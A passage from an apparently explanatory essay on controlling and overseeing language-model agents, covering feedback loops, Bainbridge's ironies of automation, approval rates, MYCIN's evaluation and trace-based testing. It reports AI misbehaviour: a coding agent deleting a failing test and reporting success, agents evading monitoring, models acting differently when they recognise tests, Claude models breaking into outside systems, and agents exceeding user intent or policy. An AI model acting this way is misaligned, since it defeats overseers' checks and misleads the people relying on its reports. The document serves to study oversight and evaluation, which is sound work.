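If both quantities are 2 units off, the score is −8. If one is exactly right and the other is 4 units off, the score is −16, so perfecting one quantity while neglecting the other results in a lower score. A model that keeps increasing *x* behaves as though the score were just *x*.

It is unclear why the change occurs. Arike and colleagues' investment agents seemed to continue patterns in their own earlier actions, and a model that has increased a quantity several times in a row may do the same here. The tasks were also minimal, and the models were from the same generation as GPT-4o mini. Newer models drifted much less in the fund experiments, so we should expect them to do better here, but a short test can easily miss a failure that begins after a long period of good behaviour.

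When the quantity to be regulated is a number, there is little reason to have a language model regulate it. An agent that manages a shop's stock can decide from sales reports that the shop needs about 100 units, and ordinary code can calculate the daily order. The older feedback method then applies in full, including the calculation of how strong a correction is safe. A harness can also refuse any order that would take the stock above 120 units, so that even a model that treats more stock as better cannot fill the warehouse.

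### What the sensor measures

Most of what people want from an agent has no such number. The simulated investment fund was an exception because its designers built it to have one. "Stay on the user's task" has no agreed state variable, so nobody can determine how large an error is or whether a correction reduced it. Two supervisors may even disagree about the error's direction, if one thinks the agent explored too much and the other thinks it stopped too soon. The conditions on *k* can't be applied without a measured error.

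Developers therefore measure a proxy, something easier to observe that usually accompanies what they want. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into outside systems during three security tests. It had used an agent to search about 141,000 transcripts, but the agent missed a set from other tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found the missing set in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that one of those transcripts contained a fourth break-in, which had happened in January, more than six months earlier.

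Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, to Claude for review. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This search is a much better sensor, but it still depends on the first scan detecting the signs and on one Claude model judging the behaviour of others. Ashby's limit on information also applies here, since no group of people could have read even the 2%.

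A language model may behave differently when it is being measured, unlike a water bath with a thermometer in it. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained models to avoid covert actions. To examine how far the improvement depended on the models recognising a test, they edited the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights, September '25* reports that removing the model's remarks that it was being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and adding such remarks lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. Part of the measured improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising that they were being tested.

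Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that later sent the police tip, caused the same problem in a different test. Anthropic did not give full results for a set of extreme scenarios because the model's output had often mentioned that it was being tested, and Anthropic did not trust the results to represent its behaviour in real situations. Simon Willison quotes this explanation from the system card, the report published with the model.

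Agents can also more directly change the measurement used for feedback. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of overstated success and of evading monitoring, each in about 2% of sessions. One agent had to convert a set of tests to a new format. It deleted a test it had failed to convert, noted this in its reasoning, and then reported the conversion as complete. A harness that counted only failing tests would have recorded an improvement, and a stronger correction based on that count would only have given the agent more reason to delete tests.

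Taking the reading from something the controlled system cannot change partly remedies this fault, and older engineers would recognise the method. A harness can run the original tests from a copy that the agent has no permission to edit, and compare the number of tests before and after. For the car window, it can read a position sensor instead of the assistant's message that the window is closed. Such direct checks of the outcome are much harder to build for a written report or a conversation, where the only available sensor is often a person or another language model reading the agent's words.

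## Keeping a person able to intervene

A person who reads an agent's output can correct the agent only if they notice a problem in time to act. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that people may notice problems too late when machines are fast.

### Wiener's argument and Samuel's reply

A machine can finish its task long before anyone understands how it worked, so human criticism may come too late. Similarly, a car may hit a wall before its driver can react. People need both a way to stop the machine and the knowledge that it is time to do so. Wiener compares lacking this knowledge to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but the patient cannot stand because they cannot sense the position of their body. He also gives the example of a bottle factory owner who programs the factory for maximum production and may go bankrupt before learning that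 production should have stopped six months earlier.

He concludes that if a machine acts too fast and irrevocably for people to interfere once it has started, they must make sure before starting it that its purpose is the one they really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

One of Wiener's examples was IBM's checkers program, which had learned to beat its programmer, Arthur Samuel. Samuel replied in *Science* four months later. In the extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that a machine has no will and that, apart from malfunctions, everything that comes out of it was put in by someone. He says any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

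Samuel's own program fits this reply badly. In his 1959 paper, Samuel reported that the program could learn to play better than he did in 8 to 10 hours. He had given it the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features that might matter, but he had not specified their weights or even whether each one was good or bad. He did write the procedure that set the weights, so in a thin sense the program's play followed from his intentions. But he could not tell from the procedure how the program would play. Developers of language models also specify a training procedure, and the trained models have tendencies that nobody wrote down. For example, GPT-5 mini tends to abandon an instruction to skip a security check but not the reverse instruction.

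Samuel may be right that machines have no will, but the bottle factory can ruin its owner without one. Two decades later, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* because computers had done so much good. That is fair evidence about the computers of 1981, but little evidence about machines that learn their behaviour and act faster than people can review it.

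Wiener's conclusion also needs some correction for language-model agents. Choosing the right purpose in advance does not determine what a learned system will pursue, and it is less urgent when people can intervene later. A harness can make an agent wait for approval before each action, and programmers can usually undo its edits to code. However, reviewing each action takes people's time, and they have to be able to judge what they are approving.

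### Supervisory control

In supervisory control, a person sets the goal, a computer runs the feedback loop, and the person watches and occasionally steps in. In 1978, while studying remotely operated undersea vehicles at MIT, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale for dividing decisions between the person and the computer. The table gives the levels in the form Sheridan later used, with examples from coding agents.

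| Level | What the computer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | A programmer works alone |
| 2–4 | Offers all the options, a few of them, or one | A chatbot suggests code to copy |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | An agent asks before each command |
| 6 | Acts unless the person objects within a set time | A command runs after a countdown |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | An agent runs commands and displays each one |
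| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | A background agent keeps a log |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to | An agent reports what it considers important |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | Nobody can see or stop the agent |

Claude Code asks by default before it runs commands or changes files, which is level 5. A user who turns on automatic approval moves it to about level 7. An agent can also work at different levels for different actions, for example by reading files freely but asking before it deletes any.

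The scale describes who has the authority to decide, but not whether the person can use that authority well, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge examined in a short paper.

### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines the role of the people who remain in an automated plant or cockpit. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of the others, including taking over when something goes wrong. Automation also removes the practice that would prepare the operator to take over. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level in a few smooth steps, but after years of only watching may make it swing around the target, as a beginner does. A takeover usually requires unusual actions, so the operator then needs more skill than average.

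Knowledge fades too, because people remember best what they use often. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Operators who ran a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone called in by an alarm may have to act at once.

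Having a person watch the machine constantly does not ensure that they can intervene. In experiments by Norman Mackworth and others, even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Making operators keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installed the computer because its judgement was better than the operator's, it is unclear how the operator can tell when the computer is wrong. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring an impossible task.

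Later measurements support her more strongly on knowledge than on manual skill. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues published tests of airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots seldom practised flying by hand but could still do it fairly well. However, they often had trouble tracking their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI assistance for colonoscopies. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of unassisted examinations before the AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the fall. People who supervise language-model agents depend almost entirely on knowledge, so they have more reason than pilots to worry about these results.

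*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that the ironies remained even though computers had become faster and more dependable. The title of *Ironies of Automation Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017) states the same conclusion.

### What an overseer will do in time

Under Ashby's law of requisite variety, the number of responses available to a regulator limits what it can achieve. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a system's intrinsic variety, which is what it can do, from its effective variety, which is what it will do in operation, given how it makes decisions. The law applies to effective variety, which is smaller. For example, a heater may be powerful enough for a blizzard but have settings that never let it run at full power. Timing also matters, since a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year will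 fail however strong its heater is.

A person at an approval prompt who can approve, refuse, edit the command, ask a question or stop the session has an intrinsic variety of five. If they always approve because they are in a hurry, their effective variety is one, or zero bits, and by Ashby's formula they cannot reduce the variety of outcomes. Adding a sixth option would not help, because they would still approve regardless of what the agent was about to do.

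Engineers can accidentally reduce an overseer's effective variety. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that engineers tend to treat variation in human performance as a fault to remove through training, procedures, design or automation, although these solutions would seldom work without that variation. Bainbridge had earlier noticed that companies trained operators to follow instructions, then relied on them to supply intelligence when the instructions did not cover the case.

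### Actions per hour and minutes per review

Suppose an agent needs approval for *n* actions an hour and a proper check takes *m* minutes. One person who does nothing else can check at most this share of them:

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{60}{n\,m}\right)$$

Two Anthropic studies help estimate a realistic value of *n*. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Each user prompt set off about 10 actions on average, and sometimes over 100. *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of an earlier study, puts the median turn, the agent's work on one prompt, at 45 seconds. Ten actions in 45 seconds would be 800 an hour. That is probably too high for one agent, because it combines an average with a median and leaves out the time users spend typing, but someone running several agents at once could reach it.

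| Actions per hour | Time available for each | Share checked at 30 seconds each | Share checked at 2 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 minutes | 100% | 100% |
| 60 | 1 minute | 100% | 50% |
| 200 | 18 seconds | 60% | 15% |
| 800 | 4.5 seconds | 15% | 4% |

If a check takes two minutes, a reviewer can check only 30 actions an hour, and approval starts to become a formality above that rate. Reading everything an agent writes would take even longer. Anthropic found that Claude wrote 2,400 words per turn on average, which would take about ten minutes to read at an ordinary pace.

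Wiener feared that a machine could act too fast for its user to intervene. Making an agent wait for approval prevents this, but checking 800 actions at 30 seconds each takes 6 hours and 40 minutes, so the user loses most of the speed that made the agent attractive. This tempts users to approve actions without reading them or to turn the prompts off.

### How users approve, delegate and interrupt

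Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. It also describes "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The acceptance rate alone doesn't show that users are inattentive, because a perfect reviewer would also accept 93% of the prompts if 93% of the agent's proposals were fine.

Many users stop approving individual actions as they gain experience. New users let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions (The Decoder, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*), while users with about 750 sessions do so in over 40% (*Measuring agent autonomy*). But *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the Anthropic study behind these figures, found that experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9% of turns,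 compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

So experienced users partly replace approval with watching, which may be a better use of their attention. But half of all turns end within about 45 seconds, which leaves little time to read and react, and an interruption rate does not show whether the user stepped in before or after any damage. Turn length at the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people will watch a screen closely for that long.

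In the larger study, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Expert users were best able to review the agent's work, but they also had more of it to review after each prompt. In sessions where the user seemed to be an expert on the task, each prompt led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with 5 actions and 600 words for novices.

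Experts did better than novices when sessions ran into trouble, as Bainbridge would have predicted. Experts ended 15% of these sessions with success confirmed by evidence such as passing tests, compared with 4% for novices. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of them, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. However, a language model rated the users' expertise from the transcripts, partly by whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them, so the rating depended in part on how the session went.

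Anthropic now offers a mode in which a second model, instead of the user, approves or blocks the agent's actions. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions, but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic considers this mode much safer than no approval at all and arguably worse than a person who checks every action carefully, but gives no miss rate for people. The 52 cases were all actions that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged later, so the test leaves out any that everyone overlooked.

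After the second model blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the program stops the agent and asks the user. By then the user may not have looked at the session for an hour, and they have to deal with an agent that keeps trying to do something the second model blocks. The operator of an automated plant is in the same position. If there is no user to ask, the program ends the process, as Bainbridge recommended wherever shutting down is simple and cheap.

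### Experiments on human review

Experimenters who know the right answers can measure how often people catch an automated system's errors, which an approval rate doesn't show. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task, and gave some students an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, its users responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When it recommended a wrong action, its users followed the recommendation about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it and the students had learned that the gauges were always right.

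Rare faults are easy to miss. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched cluttered images for particular objects. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The study didn't involve programmers or language models, so we should not expect the same percentages when people review an agent's commands. But it suggests that as agents become more reliable, their reviewers may overlook a larger share of the remaining mistakes.

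### Remedies and their results

Adding a second reviewer did not reduce errors when Skitka, Mosier and colleagues tested it in 2000. Two-person crews missed events the automation had not reported, and followed its wrong advice, as often as individuals did. Training people about these errors made them follow wrong advice less often but did not help them notice more of the unreported events. In a related experiment, people made fewer errors when they knew they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

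In 2007, Wolfe's group found that short retraining periods with many targets and full feedback helped people keep finding them when targets became rare again. Several other attempts to make people more alert to rare targets failed. Bainbridge had warned against making the working computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Separate practice sessions avoid this problem. A company could run them with recorded agent actions, many of them harmful, and tell reviewers immediately what they had missed.

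Computer assistance for human operators has had mixed results. Bainbridge cites a study in which it made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer was extra work. In another, people controlled a single simple process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. She concluded that assistance is most useful when the workload is high. Showing a reviewer a second model's opinion on every command could therefore slow them down if they have only a few commands to check.

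The advice on speed is the part of Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) most relevant to agents. If a person has to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must make them by methods and at a rate that the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. If a failure in an industrial plant would develop within seconds, the response has to be automatic. If no reliable automatic response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. For an agent, this means requiring human approval only for the few actions that people cannot undo, such as payments or deleting a customer's data, and giving reviewers enough time to check each one. If the agent needs to take more of these actions than its reviewers can check, it should not have permission to take them all.

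## Testing the whole system against expert judgement

Before a company lets an agent act without approval, it needs evidence that the agent does its job well enough, not only that it obeys the rules. For expert systems, this evidence came mainly from human experts.

### The MYCIN evaluation

An early evaluation of MYCIN was hard to interpret because the judges knew they were rating a program and disagreed about the best treatment. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, by Yu, Fagan and colleagues, describes a more careful test, first published in 1979. A doctor who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain, from a county hospital's records. The ten had to include at least one tuberculous, one fungal, one viral and one bacterial case.

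MYCIN, five infectious-disease specialists at Stanford, a research fellow, a resident (a doctor in training) and a medical student each prescribed treatment for every case from a written summary. The people could use textbooks and take as long as they liked. The treatment the hospital had given served as a tenth prescription for each case.

Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, judged the results. They saw the prescriptions in random order and did not know that a program had written some of them. Each specialist first recommended a treatment, then marked every prescription as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative or unacceptable.

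| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases a majority accepted, out of 10 | Cases that missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five Stanford specialists | 34 to 50 (42.5% to 62.5%) | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 each |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Hospital's actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

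MYCIN's score of 65% would look mediocre without the human scores for comparison. The test is good evidence that MYCIN matched the specialists but very weak evidence that it was better, because it beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80, on ten cases.

Disagreement among the judges limited how high any score could be. For one patient, MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as did four of the eight judges. The other four wanted to add a second drug, chloramphenicol, and marked penicillin alone as unacceptable. Rushby (1988) argues in *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software* that if experts agree with each other only 70% of the time, nobody should expect a program to agree with any one of them 90% of the time.

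Counting missed organisms avoids this problem, but a doctor can score well on that measure by prescribing every drug. The hospital's doctors missed no treatable organism. However, they gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough.

Experts can also be a poor standard. Rushby cites an experiment in which judges' predictions of students' university grades correlated at 0.37 with the actual grades, while a formula that gave every piece of information equal weight reached 0.60. He suggests using such formulas, where they exist, as the minimum an expert system has to beat.

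### Why good ratings did not lead to use

Doctors never used MYCIN routinely. Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) had written that routine use would require more evidence of reliability and effectiveness. The meningitis test provided some of that evidence, but did not show whether practising doctors would accept the program, whether it would help patients, what it would cost or who would be legally responsible.

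*Expert system verification and validation* (O'Keefe and O'Leary, 1993) treats usability and liability as separate questions from validity. A system that gives good advice can still be too slow or too complicated to use, and worries about liability held back expert systems for medicine and income tax. A consultation with MYCIN could take half an hour of typing answers at a terminal, because the program could not read patient records directly.

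XCON had the opposite history. A panel of 12 experts reviewed its configurations for 50 orders in five rounds, each using the last ten orders received, many of them trivial. The experts disagreed about the right way to configure a computer. DEC put XCON into use after the review, and a year later a human expert was still checking its output and changing 40% to 50% of the configurations. The acceptance test had revealed little about how XCON would perform, though the system later improved greatly.

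### Minimum and desired competency

Rushby objects that tests of 10 or 50 cases can show that a system is capable of expert work, but not how often it works badly. He therefore separates two kinds of requirement. Desired competency is how well the system should perform, usually compared with human experts. Minimum competency sets the worst performance allowed, including what must never happen.

His example is a program that planned how to load army vehicles and equipment onto transport aircraft. A good plan uses the space well, but nobody could define the best plan or easily recognise it. The minimum requirement was much clearer. During a parachute drop, the aircraft has to stay balanced as each load moves towards the door and leaves. A separate program can calculate the centre of gravity at every stage and reject any plan that lets it move too far.

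For a customer-service agent, desired competency means solving the customer's problem politely, and minimum competency means never refunding the same order twice. The two need different evidence, because a panel can compare the agent's conversations with those of experienced staff, but an average rating could hide one double refund in a thousand conversations.

Preece describes a method that tests for the most serious faults first. Testers start with actions that could hurt someone, such as opening a spacecraft's airlock before confirming that everyone is wearing a spacesuit. They then look for loss of essential functions, then failures on bad input, and finally faults in less important functions such as help screens. Nobody can expect to find every fault, so the aim is to make sure that any left in the system are harmless.

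### One case from each class

No one can test every input, so testers divide the inputs into classes that the system should treat alike and try at least one case from each. This is equivalence-class testing. It would be conclusive if every class *I* had the property

$$\forall i,j\in I:\quad \mathrm{OK}(i)\Leftrightarrow \mathrm{OK}(j)$$

where OK means that the system handles the input correctly. One success would then establish that the whole class works.

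Testers group inputs into classes using the system's requirements, which show which inputs it should treat alike, and its design, which shows which ones it will treat alike. In a medical expert system, a class might contain all sets of symptoms that indicate the same disease and trigger the same rules. The eight rows of ONCOCIN's table for the drug Cytoxan would be a reasonable starting point for defining such classes.

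Even then, one success does not prove that the whole class works. Two patients can fall in the same row but have different previous doses, and a mistake in the arithmetic might affect only one of them. Preece notes that guaranteeing the property above is as hard as proving the program correct. It is more practical to define a class so that one particular error, if present, would affect every member, because a single success then rules out that error.

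With a language model, testers can no longer tell from the design which inputs the system will treat alike. A shop's policy puts "I'd like to return the blue kettle" and "kettle's rubbish, want my money back" in the same class, but the model has no list of rules that testers could check to see whether it will do the same. In 2025, Abinitha Gourabathina and colleagues at MIT altered patients' messages in ways that should not affect treatment, such as adding typing errors or extra spaces. The four language models they tested, including GPT-4, became about 7% to 9% more likely to tell patients to manage their condition at home. Newer models may be less affected by such changes, but testers have to measure this.

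Rushby warned that expert systems could be unstable, because a small change in the input might alter which rule ran first and so produce a very different answer. He recommended slightly changing each test case and checking whether the output changed much. This method transfers well to language models and gets more information from cases that experts have already graded. But a language-model agent can also give different results for the same input, so each version of a case needs several runs.

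### Two calculations about repeated runs

Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of doing a task correctly each time, and the runs are independent. The chance that it succeeds eight times running is

$$0.9^8\approx 0.43$$

A shop that handles the same request eight times a day would see at least one failure on more than half of all days.

This calculation applies to a single task. An average of 90% over many tasks is compatible with very different results. If nine tasks out of ten always succeed and the tenth always fails, the agent completes 90% of the tasks eight times running. With *p* for each task's chance of success and *p̄* for the average over *N* tasks,

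$$\bar p^{\,8}\ \le\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i^{\,8}\ \le\ \bar p$$

so an average of 90% could mean anything from 43% to 90%. Only repeating each task can narrow this down.

The second calculation concerns failures that nobody has seen yet. If an agent fails with probability *p* on each run, the chance of 300 independent runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

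$$p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.0099$$

If an agent completes 300 runs without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that it fails at most about 1% of the time. As a rule of thumb, the limit is 3 divided by the number of clean runs. Showing that an agent makes a double refund at most once in 10,000 conversations would take about 30,000 clean runs, which is one reason to prevent double refunds in code.

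The limit applies only to the kind of use the runs sampled. In Rushby's example, a text editor has a 97% chance of working for eight hours without failure when a secretary uses it, but only 83% when a hacker does. Someone trying to trick an agent will look for the inputs that make it fail, and testing with 300 ordinary customers reveals little about those inputs.

### Repeated runs on customer-service tasks

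Rushby proposed testing an electrical fault-finding program without expert judges, by putting known faults into a simulated circuit and checking whether the program finds them. τ-bench, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues at Sierra published in 2024, tests customer-service agents in a similar way. A language model plays the customer, the agent must follow a written policy, and a program then compares the shop's database with the correct result.

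Yao and colleagues also made repeated success a standard measure. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks in a single attempt, but it succeeded in all eight attempts on fewer than 25% of them. If every task had been equally hard, it would have succeeded in all eight attempts on about 2%, so the agent must have been reliable on some tasks and poor on others.

Single-attempt scores have since risen sharply. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 scored 98.7% on the telephone-support tasks in a later version, τ²-bench. By the formula above, a model with that score would complete at least 90% of the tasks eight times in a row. But the score depends on the result, and an agent can break the policy while reaching a correct one.

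### Tests from a written manual

*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) generates tests that check each step. It takes a manual written for people and a list of tools. GPT-5.4 writes a scenario based on part of the manual, together with checks on the trace, the record of the agent's tool calls. Separately, it writes a model of what each tool requires and changes, much like an action description in STRIPS. A solver then looks for a trace that passes the checks but violates the tool model.

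In one scenario, an employee needs a monitor that is in stock. The first version of the checks required the agent to look up the inventory and assign a warehouse worker to fetch the monitor, in either order. The solver found a trace in which the agent assigned the worker before looking up the inventory. The system then added a check that the lookup comes first.

Of 703 generated scenarios, 285 made it into the final test suite. Anand and colleagues inspected every scenario that passed the automatic checks and found none where the checks and the tool model shared a mistake. However, they discarded scenarios whose conflicts the system could not resolve in five rounds, and these conflicts came mainly from ambiguous passages in the manual. The suite therefore probably contains too few situations where an agent has to use judgement.

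They ran six fairly small models five times on each task. Here are the results for five of them on 31 telephone-support tasks:

| Model | Average success per run | Tasks passed all five times | Tasks passed one to four times | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56.8% | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| Gemma4 | 53.5% | 12 | 9 | 10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.7% | 14 | 4 | 13 |
| GPT-OSS | 48.4% | 9 | 10 | 12 |
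| Qwen3 | 40.0% | 9 | 7 | 15 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-OSS have almost the same average, but Haiku was consistent on 27 of the 31 tasks and GPT-OSS on 21. A consistent failure is easier to deal with, because a developer can reproduce it and a company can keep the agent away from that task. The ranking is uncertain because there are only 31 tasks.

Across all domains, 76% of the failed checks involved a tool call that the agent never made, most often a lookup. Only 2% involved calls in the wrong order. In one task, a customer wanted to exchange an item in an order that could no longer be changed. The strongest model, Qwen3.6, made six lookups in all five runs and correctly left the order alone. In every run, Qwen3 and Gemma4 looked up the order once and then tried to change it.

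### What each kind of trace evidence can prove

Several methods can examine a trace, and Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, sets out what each can establish.

| Method | What it examines | What it can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome test | The final state and required actions | How many test runs failed | How the agent got there |
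| Rule checker | The finished trace | How many test runs broke a listed rule | Rules nobody listed |
| Support checker | What the agent had read before it acted | Whether those facts supported the action | Whether the action was allowed |
| Early-warning monitor | The run so far | What share of known failures it catches, at a given rate of false alarms | Failures unlike those it learned from |
| Gate | Each proposed call | That a forbidden call never runs | Required actions that never happen |

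Huang applied these methods, some in simplified form, to 456 recorded τ²-bench runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025. Of these, 231 failed the outcome test. Adding the rule checker raised the number of runs with a reported problem to 391, the support checker to 401 and the monitor to 407.

In one run that the outcome test passed, the agent read that a phone line's contract had ended and restored the line anyway, which the policy forbids. The agent did this in 30 of the 32 runs where it could have, and the outcome test passed 22 of them. In another run, it read twice that a customer had used only 8.7 of 15 gigabytes, told the customer so, and then sold them more data for two dollars. The sale broke none of the listed rules, but the support checker caught it.

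The total of 407 probably exaggerates how badly the agent behaved. Of the 540 rule violations that remain after excluding a formatting rule that nearly every run broke, 307 concern four troubleshooting rules. The checker decided whether these four rules applied by using information about the fault that the agent never received, so some of those violations may only be incomplete diagnoses.

Huang also shows how easily a tester can overstate a clean result. The rule allowing at most one tool call per message had no violations in 456 runs. Treating the runs as independent gives an upper bound of 0.66% on the violation rate. But the runs were four attempts at each of 114 tasks, and attempts at the same task tend to have similar outcomes. Counting each task only once raises the upper bound to 2.6%.

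The outcome test and the rules are related by a simple inequality:

$$\Pr(\text{violation})\ \le\ \Pr(\text{test fails})+\Pr(\text{violation and test passes})$$

A very high outcome score makes the first term on the right small but provides no information about the second term. Running the same test more times would not help, and neither would training a monitor on its results. When Huang trained a monitor on outcomes, it caught none of the 30 forbidden restorations. A monitor trained on the rule forbidding them caught 22, although 42 of its 64 alarms were false.

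### Physicians as judges again

Medical evaluations have stayed closest to the MYCIN method. In 2025, Tao Tu and colleagues at Google compared AMIE, a language-model system for medical conversations, with 20 primary care physicians in 159 simulated consultations. Actors played the patients and did not know whether they were talking to AMIE or a physician. Specialist physicians rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures. The primary care physicians had to use text chat, which most of them seldom use with patients, so the comparison probably understates their ability.

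Another 2025 study addressed some questions that MYCIN's evaluation left open. Robert Korom and colleagues followed 39,849 visits to 15 Penda Health clinics in Kenya, where some clinicians had a language model that checked their decisions and warned them about possible errors. Independent physicians reviewed 5,666 of the visits and found that clinicians with the model made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Patients in the two groups did not differ significantly in whether they reported feeling better. This is much stronger evidence of how useful a system is in practice than a panel's opinion of written cases, because the clinicians could ignore the advice.

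Rushby wanted developers to agree on the standard of comparison before they built anything. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) partly provides such a standard for health advice. Its 262 physicians wrote criteria for judging answers in 5,000 conversations, and a language model uses the criteria to grade each new system's answers. Developers can therefore reuse the physicians' judgement, but the language model can misapply a criterion, so physicians still need to check a sample of its grades.

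Tests of customer-service agents follow the older practice less closely. They use simulation and automatic checks well, and they repeat runs far more often than the tests of MYCIN did. But neither Huang nor Anand and colleagues had trained staff do the same tasks, so there is no human score to compare with the agents'. MANTRA also fails a run if any check fails, whatever the consequences. One of its manuals comes from a video game in which the player works as a doctor, and an agent fails a run for skipping an examination just as it does for performing unnecessary surgery. A company that wants to know which actions its agent can safely take alone would have to count these failures separately and tolerate far fewer unnecessary surgeries.

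## Reading the system's reasons

Tests measure how often a system fails, but a doctor deciding whether to follow one recommendation, or an engineer investigating one bad run, needs to know how the system reached that result. MYCIN could show this to its users. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history by MYCIN's developers, says that the 200 physicians they surveyed considered good explanations the most important requirement for a consultation program.

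### WHY and HOW in MYCIN

MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it looked for rules that could establish the identity, and the conditions of those rules became new goals. It settled each one by trying more rules or by asking the doctor. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes the history tree in which MYCIN recorded this search. Each point in the tree held a goal, the question MYCIN had asked about it, and the rules it had tried, with the reason if a rule had failed. The command WHY moved up the tree towards the main goal, and HOW moved down towards the evidence.

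In one consultation, MYCIN asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor typed WHY. MYCIN displayed rule 37, which used the answer. It had already established that the organism was rod-shaped, could grow with or without oxygen, and was gram-negative, a result from a standard staining test. If the patient had not caught the infection in hospital, there would be strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belonged to the bacterial family Enterobacteriaceae. When the doctor typed WHY again, MYCIN moved up to rule 3, which used the family to identify the organism. The doctor then asked HOW the program had established that the organism could grow with or without oxygen, and MYCIN moved down to rule 27, which had supplied evidence for this with a strength of 0.8. For the staining result, it referred the doctor to their own answer to question 11.

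MYCIN could also explain why it had not reached a particular conclusion. In one case, it had ruled out streptococcus because the only relevant rule required a round organism, and the one in question was a rod.

These explanations were accurate because the rules shown on the screen were the same rules the interpreter ran. People had built the rules from about 60 standard parts, each with an English template, so a short program could translate any rule into English. If someone had deleted rule 37, the explanation that cited it would have disappeared along with its effect on the diagnosis. The explanation feature had started as a debugging aid, a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language Lisp.

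### What the rules left out

William Clancey, who had worked on the explanations, later tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of his 1983 article, explains why this worked badly. One rule was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. MYCIN could display the rule but not the reason, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. A doctor who knows the reason also knows when to break the rule, for example when the infection could kill the child.

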